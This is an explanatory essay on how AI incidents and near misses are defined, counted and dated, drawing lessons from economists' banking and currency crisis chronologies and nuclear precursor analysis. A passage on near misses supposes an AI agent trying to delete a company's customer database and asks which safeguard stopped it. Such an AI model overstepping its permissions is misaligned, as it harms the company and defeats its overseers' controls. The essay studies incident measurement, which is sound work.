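# Defining and Dating AI Incidents and Near-Catastrophes: Lessons from Economists' Crisis Chronologies

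## Incident databases and crisis chronologies

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, police arresting an innocent person because of a wrong face-recognition match, and a fraudster using a cloned voice to get money from a parent. Several organisations keep public lists of such events, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules that require companies to act when one occurs. Both the lists and the rules depend on decisions about what counts as an incident, how much harm is required, when an incident happened, and whether a series of similar events is one incident or many.

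Economists have faced the same decisions about definitions and dates for decades. They keep dated lists, called chronologies, of banking crises, currency crises (sharp falls in a currency's value) and recessions, and they have measured how much their conclusions change when they use a different list. Their experience is useful to anyone who counts AI incidents, though not all of it applies.

### Who compiles the lists of AI incidents

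Much of the research in this area starts from one list, the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020, according to its *Blog*. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. The founders borrowed the idea from aviation, and the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns crew members. Investigators archive both, so airlines also learn from cases in which nobody was harmed. AI has no equally settled vocabulary, and the AIID's editors accept or reject each report under a growing set of rules.

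Anyone can submit a news article or another public document to the AI Incident Database, and its editors ask people on the *About* page to submit when in doubt. An editor then either opens a new numbered incident or attaches the report to an existing one. Reports outnumber incidents by about four to one. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026.

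A few people do most of the work of compiling incident databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) names two incident editors, and its tally of contributors in mid-2026 credited one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. All anonymous submitters together had 156. What one editor reads therefore visibly affects which incidents the database contains. Between May and July 2026 the AIID gained 148 incidents, and at least fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated election videos there prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021, so incident numbers reflect the order in which editors processed the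 incidents, not when they occurred.

By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database home page was 1828. This is a serial number, so it only approximates the total. Each incident gets one number, however much harm it involved. One entry on that page covers a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that scraped a stone wall and hurt nobody, while another covers a scam ring in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

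The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, automates the whole process for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). Software takes articles from Event Registry, a news aggregator, and groups those that cover the same event. An AI model writes the labels and a justification for each entry. According to the OECD, the monitor had about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, about 18,935 on 10 November and about 19,565 on 2 December.

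These totals take in AI hazards as well as incidents. A hazard, in the OECD's vocabulary, is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident, and the monitor applies the term broadly. Its hazards for 2 December include a warning from Elon Musk that AI could end humanity, and a talk in which the Greek prime minister cautioned students about deepfakes. A stricter rule shrinks the total a good deal. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three databases in early September 2026, had a language model discard every AIM event without actual harm, and merged duplicates. From AIM, 6,129 incidents remained. (Hazards do not explain the whole gap: where an AIM record matched an incident in one of the hand-curated databases, the researchers counted it there.)

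The third database in that pool was AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Its compilers work by hand from public sources, accept submissions, and include algorithms and automation that may not strictly be AI. Allmendinger and colleagues count 2,872 incidents in AIAAIC and the AIID combined. The AIID's incident numbers had not yet reached 1828 at that point, so about a thousand or more of those incidents must come from AIAAIC alone.

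The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID and adds none of its own. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 AIID incidents, which a language model sorted by risk, cause, harm and severity. The team has so far checked this method only on a small scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. Any incident the AIID's editors missed is also missing from the tracker, so a trend that appears in both still comes from a single source.

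### What economists mean by a chronology

A chronology is a dated list of events compiled under stated rules. For banking crises, the simplest form is a grid with a row for each country and a column for each year. Ireland, for example, has a mark in 2008 and a blank in 2005. The blank matters as much as the mark because it means the compiler looked at Ireland in 2005 and found no crisis. *Historical Banking Crises* (Baron and Dieckelmann, 2021) is a much more detailed chronology. It covers 47 countries since 1870 and records each crisis's causes, bank failures, creditor panics and government response. Baron and Dieckelmann built it partly because they saw faults in the existing lists.

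In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, dates recessions from the month economic activity peaks to the month it reaches a trough. One recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009, and the next ran only from February to April 2020. The committee uses monthly figures on jobs, income, spending and production, but it applies judgement and has no fixed formula.

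Researchers use these lists the most. An economist who wants to know whether recessions last longer after a banking crisis needs to know which recessions followed one. AI researchers have started doing similar work. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company had disclosed no risk of that type either before the incident or in its next filing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of failures by AI agents (programs that act through other software tools) to check a well-known security test. All 1,054 cases in the test begin with an attacker, but 92 of the 487 records in the registry are safety failures with no attacker.

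Forecasters also need crisis chronologies to train early-warning models. A model for banking crises learns which patterns in data such as credit growth and house prices precede the crises listed in the chronology. If the list has a crisis in the wrong year, the model learns the wrong warning signs. Bank supervisors consult these models when they decide how much extra capital banks should build up during a boom. Nothing comparable exists for AI harm, and Kumar and colleagues say that their registry cannot support estimates of how often agents fail.

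Definitions matter most when regulation or automatic action depends on them. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires an action once a stated condition is met. The US Extended Benefits programme, for example, adds weeks of unemployment pay when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. It uses the unemployment rate rather than official recession dates, which usually arrive many months late. AI law now has triggers as well. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), the European Union's AI Act gives companies two days to notify the authorities of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.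 Each law has its own definition of a reportable event, so the same event can be classified differently in a regulator's files and a public database.

### The choices behind every list

Anyone who compiles a chronology has to make several choices. They need an event criterion, the kind of evidence that qualifies something for the list. For a banking crisis, this might be a run by depositors or a government rescue; for AI, it might be proven harm, a lawsuit that alleges harm, or a near miss, meaning an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. The compiler must also choose a severity threshold, the level of harm or disruption above which an event counts, and a date for each event, such as the day the harm began or the day the press reported it.

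Databases also need a merging rule to decide when several occurrences count as one event. The simpler task is removing duplicate records. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate records and kept 487 after removing 115 duplicates. It is harder to decide how to count separate events that resemble each other. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed merge leaves a duplicate.

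The last choice is whether to classify events in real time, using only what people knew at the moment of deciding, or in hindsight, drawing on what came out later. Because entries arrive late and compilers correct old ones, a dataset also has vintages, or versions as it stood on particular days. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the AIID's figures for past years keep changing.

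Six invented events show how much the choices matter. All happen in Year 1, and the press reports all but the hospital case within days.

- In March, a hospital's AI triage tool ranks an urgent case as routine, and the patient dies. The public learns of it only from a lawsuit in February of Year 2.
- In May, a chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. A pharmacist notices, and the patient never takes it.
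- In early June, fraudsters with a cloned voice take €900 from a pensioner.
- A week later, the same fraudsters use the same tool to take €1,200 from another pensioner.
- In September, a minister warns that AI could disable the power grid.
- In November, a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, who breaks a wrist. In March of Year 2, investigators find that a person was steering the robot by remote control and that its AI had no part in the crash.

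Five compilers now draw up a list of AI incidents for Year 1.

| List | What counts | Severity threshold | Date used | The two scams | Compiled | Entries for Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harm or plausible harm | None | First public report | Separate | End of Year 1 | Dose error, scam, scam, warning, robot crash (5) |
| B | Harm or near miss | None | Day of the event | One event | June of Year 2 | Hospital death, dose error, scams (3) |
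| C | Harm only | Injury, death or a loss of €2,000 | Day of the event | Separate | End of Year 1 | Robot crash (1) |
| D | Harm only | Injury, death or a loss of €2,000 | Day of the event | Separate | June of Year 2 | Hospital death (1) |
| E | Harm only | Injury, death or a loss of €2,000 | Day of the event | One event | June of Year 2 | Hospital death, scams (2) |

The totals range from one to five, and no event appears on every list. Lists C and D use the same rules, applied at different times. They have the same total but no entry in common, a difference that the yearly counts alone would not show. Merging lowers the count on list B but raises it on list E, because neither scam reaches €2,000 alone but together they come to €2,100. If the compiler of list B had dated events by their first public report, the hospital death would have moved to Year 2.

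### Official statistics and news reports

Economists make these choices with better data. Governments and central banks publish figures on output, employment and bank lending whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the set of countries changes slowly. Baron and Dieckelmann's database covers 47 countries over a century and a half, or roughly 7,000 country-years. Economists can calculate the frequency of crises by dividing their number by the number of country-years.

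AI incident lists don't record how often AI was used without harm. A compiler knows about the chatbot conversations that ended badly and made the news, but not how many conversations took place. The lists therefore lack a measure of exposure, the amount of AI use in which harm could have occurred, which has been growing and changing in kind. Kumar and colleagues' registry has one record from 2022 and 486 from the years since, and nobody can tell from the registry how much of that increase reflects more agents, worse agents or more people looking for incidents. The OECD makes one crude correction on its AIM page, noting that incidents have recently drawn more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

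News is also an uneven source. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the databases miss whatever journalists miss and over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world. The companies' own filings add little, as they cover fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. A few websites can also change the results substantially. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, but in 40% when they excluded records from the ten most frequent websites.

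AI incident databases differ from economists' crisis chronologies only in degree, at least for banking crises. No statistical office publishes a series on banking crises, and for the nineteenth century economists depend on histories and old newspapers, much as AI trackers depend on current newspapers. Economists have worked on the problem far longer and still publish rival lists. Better reporting of AI incidents would add many missing events, but compilers would still have to choose a threshold and a merging rule.

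## What kind of evidence puts an event on the list

A banking crisis can show up in three ways. Depositors and other creditors may panic and pull their money from many banks at once. Banks may lose so much on bad loans that they can no longer lend normally, whether or not anyone panics. Or the government may step in with emergency loans, guarantees or nationalisation. Some economists have come close to defining a banking crisis as a panic. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia, whose list starts in 1970, look instead for several major government measures at once.

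The resulting lists differ considerably. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, compared six of them, using Germany as an example. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff list seven German crises between 1880 and 2008, and Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor list six between 1873 and 2008. Both lists include 1891, 1901 and 2008, plus a crisis in the Great Depression that one dates to 1929 and the other to 1931. The remaining five crises (1873, 1880, 1907, 1925 and 1977) each appear on only one list.

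All six lists rely mainly on written accounts. Historians and journalists notice a queue outside a bank more readily than a portfolio of bad loans, so such lists probably miss crises in which banks lost heavily but depositors didn't run.

### Finding losses in share prices

Baron and colleagues used bank share prices to detect trouble whether or not anyone had noticed a crisis. When loans go bad, shareholders lose money first, because depositors and bondholders have a prior claim on whatever the bank still owns. Bank share prices should therefore fall sharply whenever banks suffer serious losses, with or without a panic.

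They built yearly indexes of bank shares for 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, counting dividends and adjusting for inflation. For the early decades they copied many prices by hand from newspapers such as the *Berliner Börsen-Zeitung* and the *Journal de Bruxelles*. They define a bank equity crash as a fall of more than 30% within a year, and found 263 cases, each a single country in a single year.

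Bank shares can also fall because the whole stock market falls, so the researchers built a second index for companies outside finance and estimated what followed a crash in each. Three years after a crash in bank shares, real GDP was 3.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, and bank credit had fallen by 5.7 percentage points relative to GDP. A crash in other companies' shares also preceded lower GDP, but bank credit hardly changed. This contrast is good evidence that bank shares track the condition of banks in particular.

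Baron and colleagues then sorted the crashes by whether a panic accompanied them. They searched the historical record of each crash for sudden withdrawals at more than one of the country's largest banks or at more than ten smaller ones, severe strain in lending between banks, or a sudden flight of foreign money. If any of these occurred within three years of the crash, they classified it as a panic. They set a low threshold so that no panics would end up in the non-panic group.

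| Type of episode | Number | Real GDP after three years | Bank credit relative to GDP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with panic | 34 | −4.9% | −9.1 points |
| Crash without panic | 109 | −2.8% | −3.4 points |
| Panic without crash | 67 | No significant change | No significant change |

Panics made things worse, but banks could do lasting damage without one. When the researchers counted only crashes in which many banks also failed, most of the difference disappeared: GDP was 5.1% lower without a panic and 5.0% lower with one. (They don't claim that bank losses caused all of this. Indebted households and weak companies may have contributed to both the losses and the slump.)

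A chronicler would be very likely to record the 67 panics without a crash, but on average nothing measurable followed them. Some may have hit regional or private banks, which the share indexes cover poorly. Even so, a list that depends on panics will include some episodes that did little damage and omit others that did a lot.

Canada in the Great Depression is one omission. Only one Canadian bank failed, and there was no panic, because regulators let weak banks stay open and depositors assumed that the government would back them. Yet the losses were large and may partly explain why the Canadian slump was so severe. Similarly, most of Japan's major banks were close to insolvency from 1991 to 1996, but the panic came only in late 1997. Baron and colleagues call episodes with neither a panic nor widespread bank failures "quiet crises", and they found that GDP fell nearly as much after these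 as after crashes in general.

A fall in bank shares was also usually an earlier sign of a crisis than a panic. The researchers had monthly data for 93 crises that included a panic, and on average the panic came 7.5 months after bank shares had fallen 30% from their peak. The fall in shares came first in 69 cases, the panic came first in 19, and both came in the same month in five. In the United States, bank shares passed the 30% mark in February 2008, seven months before the panic that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

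Baron and colleagues then drew up their own chronology. They took every case in which bank shares had fallen by 30% in total and kept those for which written sources also showed widespread bank failures. They added the panics to these. The new list has 27 crises that appear on none of the six older lists. A few were too recent to have been included, such as the eurozone crises of 2011, but others had been forgotten. One of the forgotten crises was in Belgium in 1876, when bank shares fell by 37.4% and several large banks had to reorganise. On average, the 27 additions were more severe than the other crises on the new list.

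The researchers also removed 53 crises, which were much milder on average. They call only some of these spurious, meaning that the crisis probably never happened and was listed because of a historical or typing error. The German crisis of 1977 rests on a remark by Reinhart and Rogoff that "Giro institutions faced problems". Baron and colleagues found no support for it in newspapers of the time, and bank shares had fallen by only 11.7%. An Italian crisis of 1935 passed through three publications, each relying on the one before. Italy's banking crisis had begun in 1930, and the only bank to close in 1935 had been under state control for years.

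The new chronology also excludes quiet crises, despite the damage that followed them. A fall in share prices with no other sign of trouble might only reflect a change in investors' mood, and the researchers wanted a list free of false alarms, even if it leaned towards severe cases. They present it as one possible version and write that "there is no single correct definition of a banking crisis". The shorter list is better for studies that need undisputed cases, but a study of the total cost of bank losses would do better with the full set of share-price crashes.

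### Three definitions of an AI incident

Similarly, AI researchers had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The organisations behind the three main databases each use their own definition, and small differences in wording determine which events qualify.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definition of an AI incident: an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm must have actually occurred and must be one of four kinds: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental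 health, financial loss counts as harm to property, and damage to a person's reputation counts as a breach of rights. If the harm is only plausible, the event is a hazard.

To be listed in the AIID, an event must be an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". The harm may be to people, property or the environment. Most importantly, it only has to be alleged. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations and does not judge whether each one is true. Near harm, roughly a narrow escape, also qualifies.

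AIAAIC's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, requires that a "sudden known or unknown event" become public. The event must also amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and it must do harm or have the potential to.

| | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | No, near harm is enough | No, potential harm is enough |
| Is an allegation enough? | Not in the wording | Yes | Not in the wording |
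| Must the event be public? | No | Yes in practice, because each entry needs a public source | Yes |
| Can it be a lasting state of affairs? | Yes, a "circumstance" | Only as a traceable episode | No, it must be "sudden" |
| What is AI's part? | It leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | It "is implicated" | Not in the wording |

Suppose a job applicant sues an employer, alleging that the screening software it had used for two years rejected her because of her age. While the case is pending, an AIID editor can enter it with "allegedly" in the title. Someone who applied the OECD's definition strictly would have to wait for evidence that the software had violated her rights. AIAAIC requires a "sudden" event that becomes public. The lawsuit makes the matter public, but two years of screening is hard to call sudden.

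The compilers don't always follow their own wording. The OECD's monitor takes its events from news articles, many of which report allegations. AIAAIC's collection covers job displacement and environmental damage, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), and neither tends to be sudden. However, AIAAIC keeps a separate category for "issues", which held 411 entries in September 2024, compared with 1,009 incidents.

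A database that accepts allegations will include some that turn out to be false. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise a record when later reporting undermines it, and to reclassify or remove it if no evidence of AI involvement remains. But other researchers may have copied the entry by then, as happened with Italy in 1935. The MIT tracker, for example, takes all its incidents from the AIID. However, a database that waited for courts to rule would be years behind and would omit every case settled without an admission.

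### The five-question test

AIID editors decide what to include by means of five questions, which Atherton and McGregor set out in their guide:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model may be unknown.
3. Did the AI system help cause the harm?
4. Is there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

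The third question is the hardest. To answer it, the editors use what lawyers call a but-for test, asking whether the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If so, the AI was not a cause. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one.

A court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell qualifies for the list. Its emergency motion in a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, contained AI-generated legal errors. The filing is a specific event, and the AI is identifiable as a text-generating tool even if nobody names the product. Without the AI's output, those errors would probably not have reached the court. The other parties to the case had to deal with a defective motion, which is more than an inconvenience, and the filing is a public document. If a colleague had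 caught the errors in a private draft, the case would have failed the fourth question.

Atherton and McGregor give an example of an event that does not qualify, in which a company collects employee data for an AI programme and then exposes the data through ordinary faults in its access controls. The leak is a specific event and it causes harm, but the AI did nothing to cause it, and the same faults would have exposed a payroll file.

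This second example also shows that the wording of the but-for test matters. Without the AI programme, the company might never have collected the data, and in that sense the leak would not have happened but for AI. The editors avoid this result by asking only about the system's own action or output, not why the company started the project. Perset and Aranda draw the boundary more widely. Under the OECD's definition, developing a system can itself be harmful, for example when a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

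The test is known to work poorly when something else would have caused the same harm. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice might otherwise have hired an actor, and the victim might have lost the same money. This case probably still passes because of the phrase "in substantially the same way", since a scam with an actor is a different scam. The phrase helps less when a screening tool rejects an applicant whom a human recruiter would also have rejected. An editor rarely has enough information to tell whether the same harm would have happened anyway, and has to judge from the details in the source.

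Economists can put a country on a list of banking crises before anyone agrees on what caused the crisis, because a banking crisis is defined by the condition of the banks. An AI incident is defined by its cause, so every entry on an AI list contains a causal claim. The compiler needs evidence that an AI system caused the harm, as well as clear evidence that the harm occurred.

### Harm without a headline

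AI can cause large-scale harm that no journalist reports, no victim sues over and no regulator investigates, much as a banking crisis can happen without a panic. For example, a hospital's software may repeatedly rank urgent patients too low, while staff attribute the resulting deaths to the patients' illnesses. A hiring tool may reject thousands of suitable people, none of whom learns why.

The main databases would miss such cases, for different reasons. AIAAIC's definition excludes events that never become public. The OECD's definition would include them, but the OECD's monitor searches the news and so would not find them. The AIID needs a public source, and Atherton and McGregor warn that the database may under-represent harm inside private organisations and harm "unfolding as ordinary administration".

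The AIID's rules can exclude this kind of harm even after someone has measured it. McGregor, Paeth and Lam called the database's definition "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), because a risk has to materialise before it qualifies. Under the current guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events goes into a separate category called "issues".

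In a hypothetical case, an employer's recruiters reject 2,000 of every 10,000 qualified applicants. The employer then installs an AI screening tool that rejects the same 2,000 and another 300. The employer's records show the increase clearly. But if nobody can tell which 300 applicants the tool added, each of the 2,300 rejected people has only a 13% chance of being one of them. None of them can say that they would "probably" have avoided rejection without the tool, although 300 of them certainly would have.

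Atherton and McGregor do allow an editor to record a consequential decision about an identifiable group, so an investigator with access to the employer's records might establish a single incident with the applicants as the harmed party. The classification therefore depends as much on access to records as on the definition. If only the rise in the rejection rate becomes public, the case is more likely to remain an issue.

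AI developers could supply the measure of exposure that news-based lists lack. A company that runs a chatbot can count its users and conversations, and use software to flag conversations that suggest distress, fraud or dangerous advice. It can then calculate the rate of flagged conversations and see whether it rises.

The rate is harder to interpret. Suppose 500 of every million users are in a serious mental health crisis, and the software correctly flags 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it adds about 1,000 people, and fewer than three in ten of those flagged are really in crisis. We also can't tell from the rate whether the chatbot made anyone worse, made them better or had no effect, because many people in distress would have been so without it.

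A sudden change would be more informative. If the share of flagged conversations doubled in the week after the company updated its model, and neither the users nor the flagging software had changed, investigators would have reason to suspect the update. They could then read a sample of conversations, with protections for privacy, and look into what had happened to the users. Baron and colleagues used share prices in a similar way, to decide which years to look up in the historical record.

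But usage figures are weaker evidence than share prices. Many investors with money at stake set the price of a bank's shares, and newspapers printed it every day, whether the news was good or bad. An AI developer chooses what to count, can change its method and may decide not to publish. Baron and colleagues could also check their measure against other people's records of later GDP and bank lending. The equivalent for chatbot harm would be hospital admissions, fraud losses or complaints linked to the use of a particular system, and such links are difficult to make.

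Developers also cannot detect every incident that matters. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly, and that finding these depends on reports from the people affected. They cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though these were production faults that the companies were actively looking for. Harm is even harder for a developer to detect when it occurs after a user closes the chat window, or in a hospital that bought the software from a reseller.

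Usage figures would probably work best for harm that appears in the conversation itself, such as instructions for self-harm or a fraud script, and worst for hiring, lending and medical triage, where the harm happens afterwards. Employers, banks and hospitals have better evidence in their records, which they can use to compare outcomes before and after introducing an AI system.

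## How to define a near miss or near-catastrophe

Unreported harm may still show up in a company's records, but a near miss causes no harm, so anyone who lists near misses has to judge how close each event came to causing it. Almost any event looks close if we imagine enough other things going wrong. For example, a chatbot that recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug could kill someone if the patient believes it and the pharmacist misses the error. Anyone who lists near-catastrophes must also judge how bad the harm could have been.

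Compilers have tried three approaches to defining a near miss. AI Incident Database (AIID) editors ask what prevented the harm. The US nuclear regulator estimates how likely the harm was. Economists who study currency attacks measure how hard governments had to work to resist them.

### What prevented the harm

For an event to count as near harm in the AIID, the AI system must have helped create a chain of events that "could readily have produced harm", and an external factor must have stopped it. Atherton and McGregor specify that this factor must be independent of the system, so a built-in safeguard that works as designed doesn't qualify.

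If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, the event also counts, as long as sources document both the scam and the intervention. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error or an "issue".

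The rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked, such as every harmful request a chatbot refuses. An outsider's intervention also suggests the designers hadn't prepared for the failure.

However, it is often unclear where the system ends. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and an organisation's workflows. A worker who happens to walk past the robot is clearly outside the system. But if the company pays someone to watch the robot with a hand on the emergency stop, that person may be part of the system, and pressing the button may be a safeguard working as designed, even though the robot is equally dangerous in both cases.

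The problem gets worse when there are several layers of protection. For example, if a company's AI agent tried to delete the customer database, the result would depend on who or what stopped it.

| What stops the deletion | Near harm under the AIID's rule? |
|---|---|
| The agent's own check before it acts | No |
| Permission software that the company put around the agent | Probably not |
| An employee who must approve every deletion | Unclear, because the employee may be part of the system |
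| An engineer from another department who happens to notice | Yes |

If the agent's check and the permission software both fail and the employee then refuses approval, the company has had a narrow escape, but an editor might leave it out because the rule covers only the last barrier. The two barriers that failed earlier are just as informative as the last one.

The exemption for built-in safeguards could also become a loophole if lawmakers copied it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes this problem with US data breaches. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI company legally required to report near misses would have a similar reason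 to describe a lucky escape as a safeguard working as designed.

The OECD's definition of a hazard requires only that harm be plausible, so it doesn't matter what stopped the harm. Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses. The robot that shut itself down could therefore qualify, but so could a design flaw in a robot that nobody has switched on yet.

Perset and Aranda also define a serious hazard, the closest official term to a near-catastrophe, as one that could plausibly lead to a death or other serious harm. The term also covers a possible "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The category therefore ranges from one possible death to the breakdown of a society, and it mixes narrow escapes with risks that have existed for years. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a combination of probability and severity, but their definition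 of a hazard sets no minimum probability.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* offers a finer division into hazards, situations, near misses and harm events. A robot's faulty sensor is a hazard. When the robot starts work beside people, the hazard becomes a situation. If its arm then swings past someone's head, that is a near miss, and if the arm hits them, that is a harm event. This division separates near misses from ongoing risks, but anyone compiling a chronology still has to decide how close the arm must come to count as a near miss.

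### How likely the harm was

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a near miss numerically. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), shortly after the Three Mile Island accident damaged a reactor core. A review committee had recommended this kind of analysis the year before.

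A precursor is an event that could have been a step towards core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives two measures. The first applies when something upsets the plant, such as a loss of outside power:

*Conditional core damage probability = P(core damage, given the upset and the equipment failures that occurred)*

The second applies when equipment was faulty for a while but nothing upset the plant:

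*Increase in core damage probability = P(core damage in that period with the fault) − P(core damage in that period without it)*

In both cases, analysts treat whatever failed as having failed, and they assume that whatever worked could have failed at its usual rate.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a nuclear plant that loses outside power relies on two emergency generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If both fail, the operators have a 5% chance of not restoring power before the core is damaged. Assuming these failures are independent, a loss of outside power leads to core damage with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 50,000. If one generator is already broken, the probability rises to 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000.

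Now suppose outside power never failed, but inspectors found that one generator had been broken for three months. If the plant loses outside power once every 50 years on average, the chance of a loss in those three months was about 0.5%. The broken generator raised the probability of core damage by 0.005 × (0.001 − 0.00002), or about 5 in a million. If it had been broken for only two weeks, the increase would have been less than 1 in a million.

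The NRC's basic cut-off is 1 in a million, so the three-month fault is a precursor and the two-week fault isn't. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, where inspectors found cracked nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and faults in the emergency cooling equipment. The NRC put the increase in core damage probability at 6 in 1,000, although no event had disrupted the plant's operation.

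This method treats safeguards inside and outside the system the same way. An automatic shutdown and an alert worker both count as safeguards that might have failed. An event also scores higher when several safeguards have already failed, which solves the problem of the deleted database.

A numerical cut-off can still include a less risky event and leave out a riskier one. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a transformer fire at the Waterford plant had a core damage probability of 6 in a million and a loss of outside power at South Texas had one of 4 in a million, but only the South Texas event counted as a precursor. For upsets, the NRC raises the cut-off at some plants to match the risk from losing the normal means of cooling, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. Waterford's cut-off was 18 in a million, so the fire was left out.

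The number of precursors is also a poor measure of total risk. The NRC found 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the combined risk.

To do the same for AI, analysts would first need to agree on the outcome they wanted to avoid. Core damage is a single physical event, whereas an AI catastrophe could be a blackout, an epidemic or a financial collapse, and each would need its own calculation. Analysts would also need a steady supply of reports. US law requires nuclear operators to report certain events, and the NRC identified ten precursors for 2024, nine from its review of 165 such reports and one from an inspection.

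The hardest part would be building a model of each AI system and its safeguards. The NRC has a risk model for every plant, and even these are incomplete. Earthquakes were missing from some of them until December 2017, and most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant.

AI developers have the advantage of being able to test a software safeguard thousands of times, but testing safeguards separately may understate how often they fail together. If a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and a human reviewer misses 10%, only 0.5% get past both if the failures are independent. But the requests that the filter misses may be unusually well disguised. If the reviewer misses 60% of those, 3% get through, six times as many. Nuclear engineers also deal with failures that share a cause, but pumps and valves don't face an attacker who keeps trying until something works. AI developers also replace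 their models often, so the failure rates would soon be out of date.

For now, the method seems most realistic where an AI system has a narrow job and a clear worst outcome, as with a driverless car or a drug pump. For a general-purpose chatbot, an analyst could perhaps give a rough range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and list the assumptions behind it.

### How hard the defenders had to work

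Currency crises show how to detect narrow escapes without estimating probabilities. Many governments have promised to hold their currency at a fixed rate, or peg, against another. If investors expect the peg to break, they sell the currency. The central bank can then let the currency fall, spend its foreign reserves to buy it back, or raise interest rates to make holding it more attractive. A list of devaluations would omit every sell-off that the central bank stopped by spending reserves or raising rates.

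Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1994), in *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, therefore combined all three in an index of exchange market pressure. For the European currencies in their study, it was:

*Pressure = % fall in the currency + 7 × rise in interest rates − 0.08 × % change in reserves*

The fall is against the German mark, and the other two changes are relative to Germany's. The weights, 7 and 0.08, stop the most volatile part, reserves, from dominating the index. Reserves swing much more from month to month than exchange rates do.

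Three cases from the autumn of 1992, when investors attacked several European currencies, show how it works.

| | Fall in the currency | Interest rates | Reserves | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, September | 6.00 | 7 × 0.24 = 1.68 | 0.08 × 133.90 = 10.71 | 18.4 |
| France, September | 0.21 | 7 × 0.33 = 2.31 | 0.08 × 155.58 = 12.45 | 14.9 |
| Ireland, November | −0.34 | 7 × 2.34 = 16.38 | 0.08 × 33.58 = 2.69 | 18.7 |

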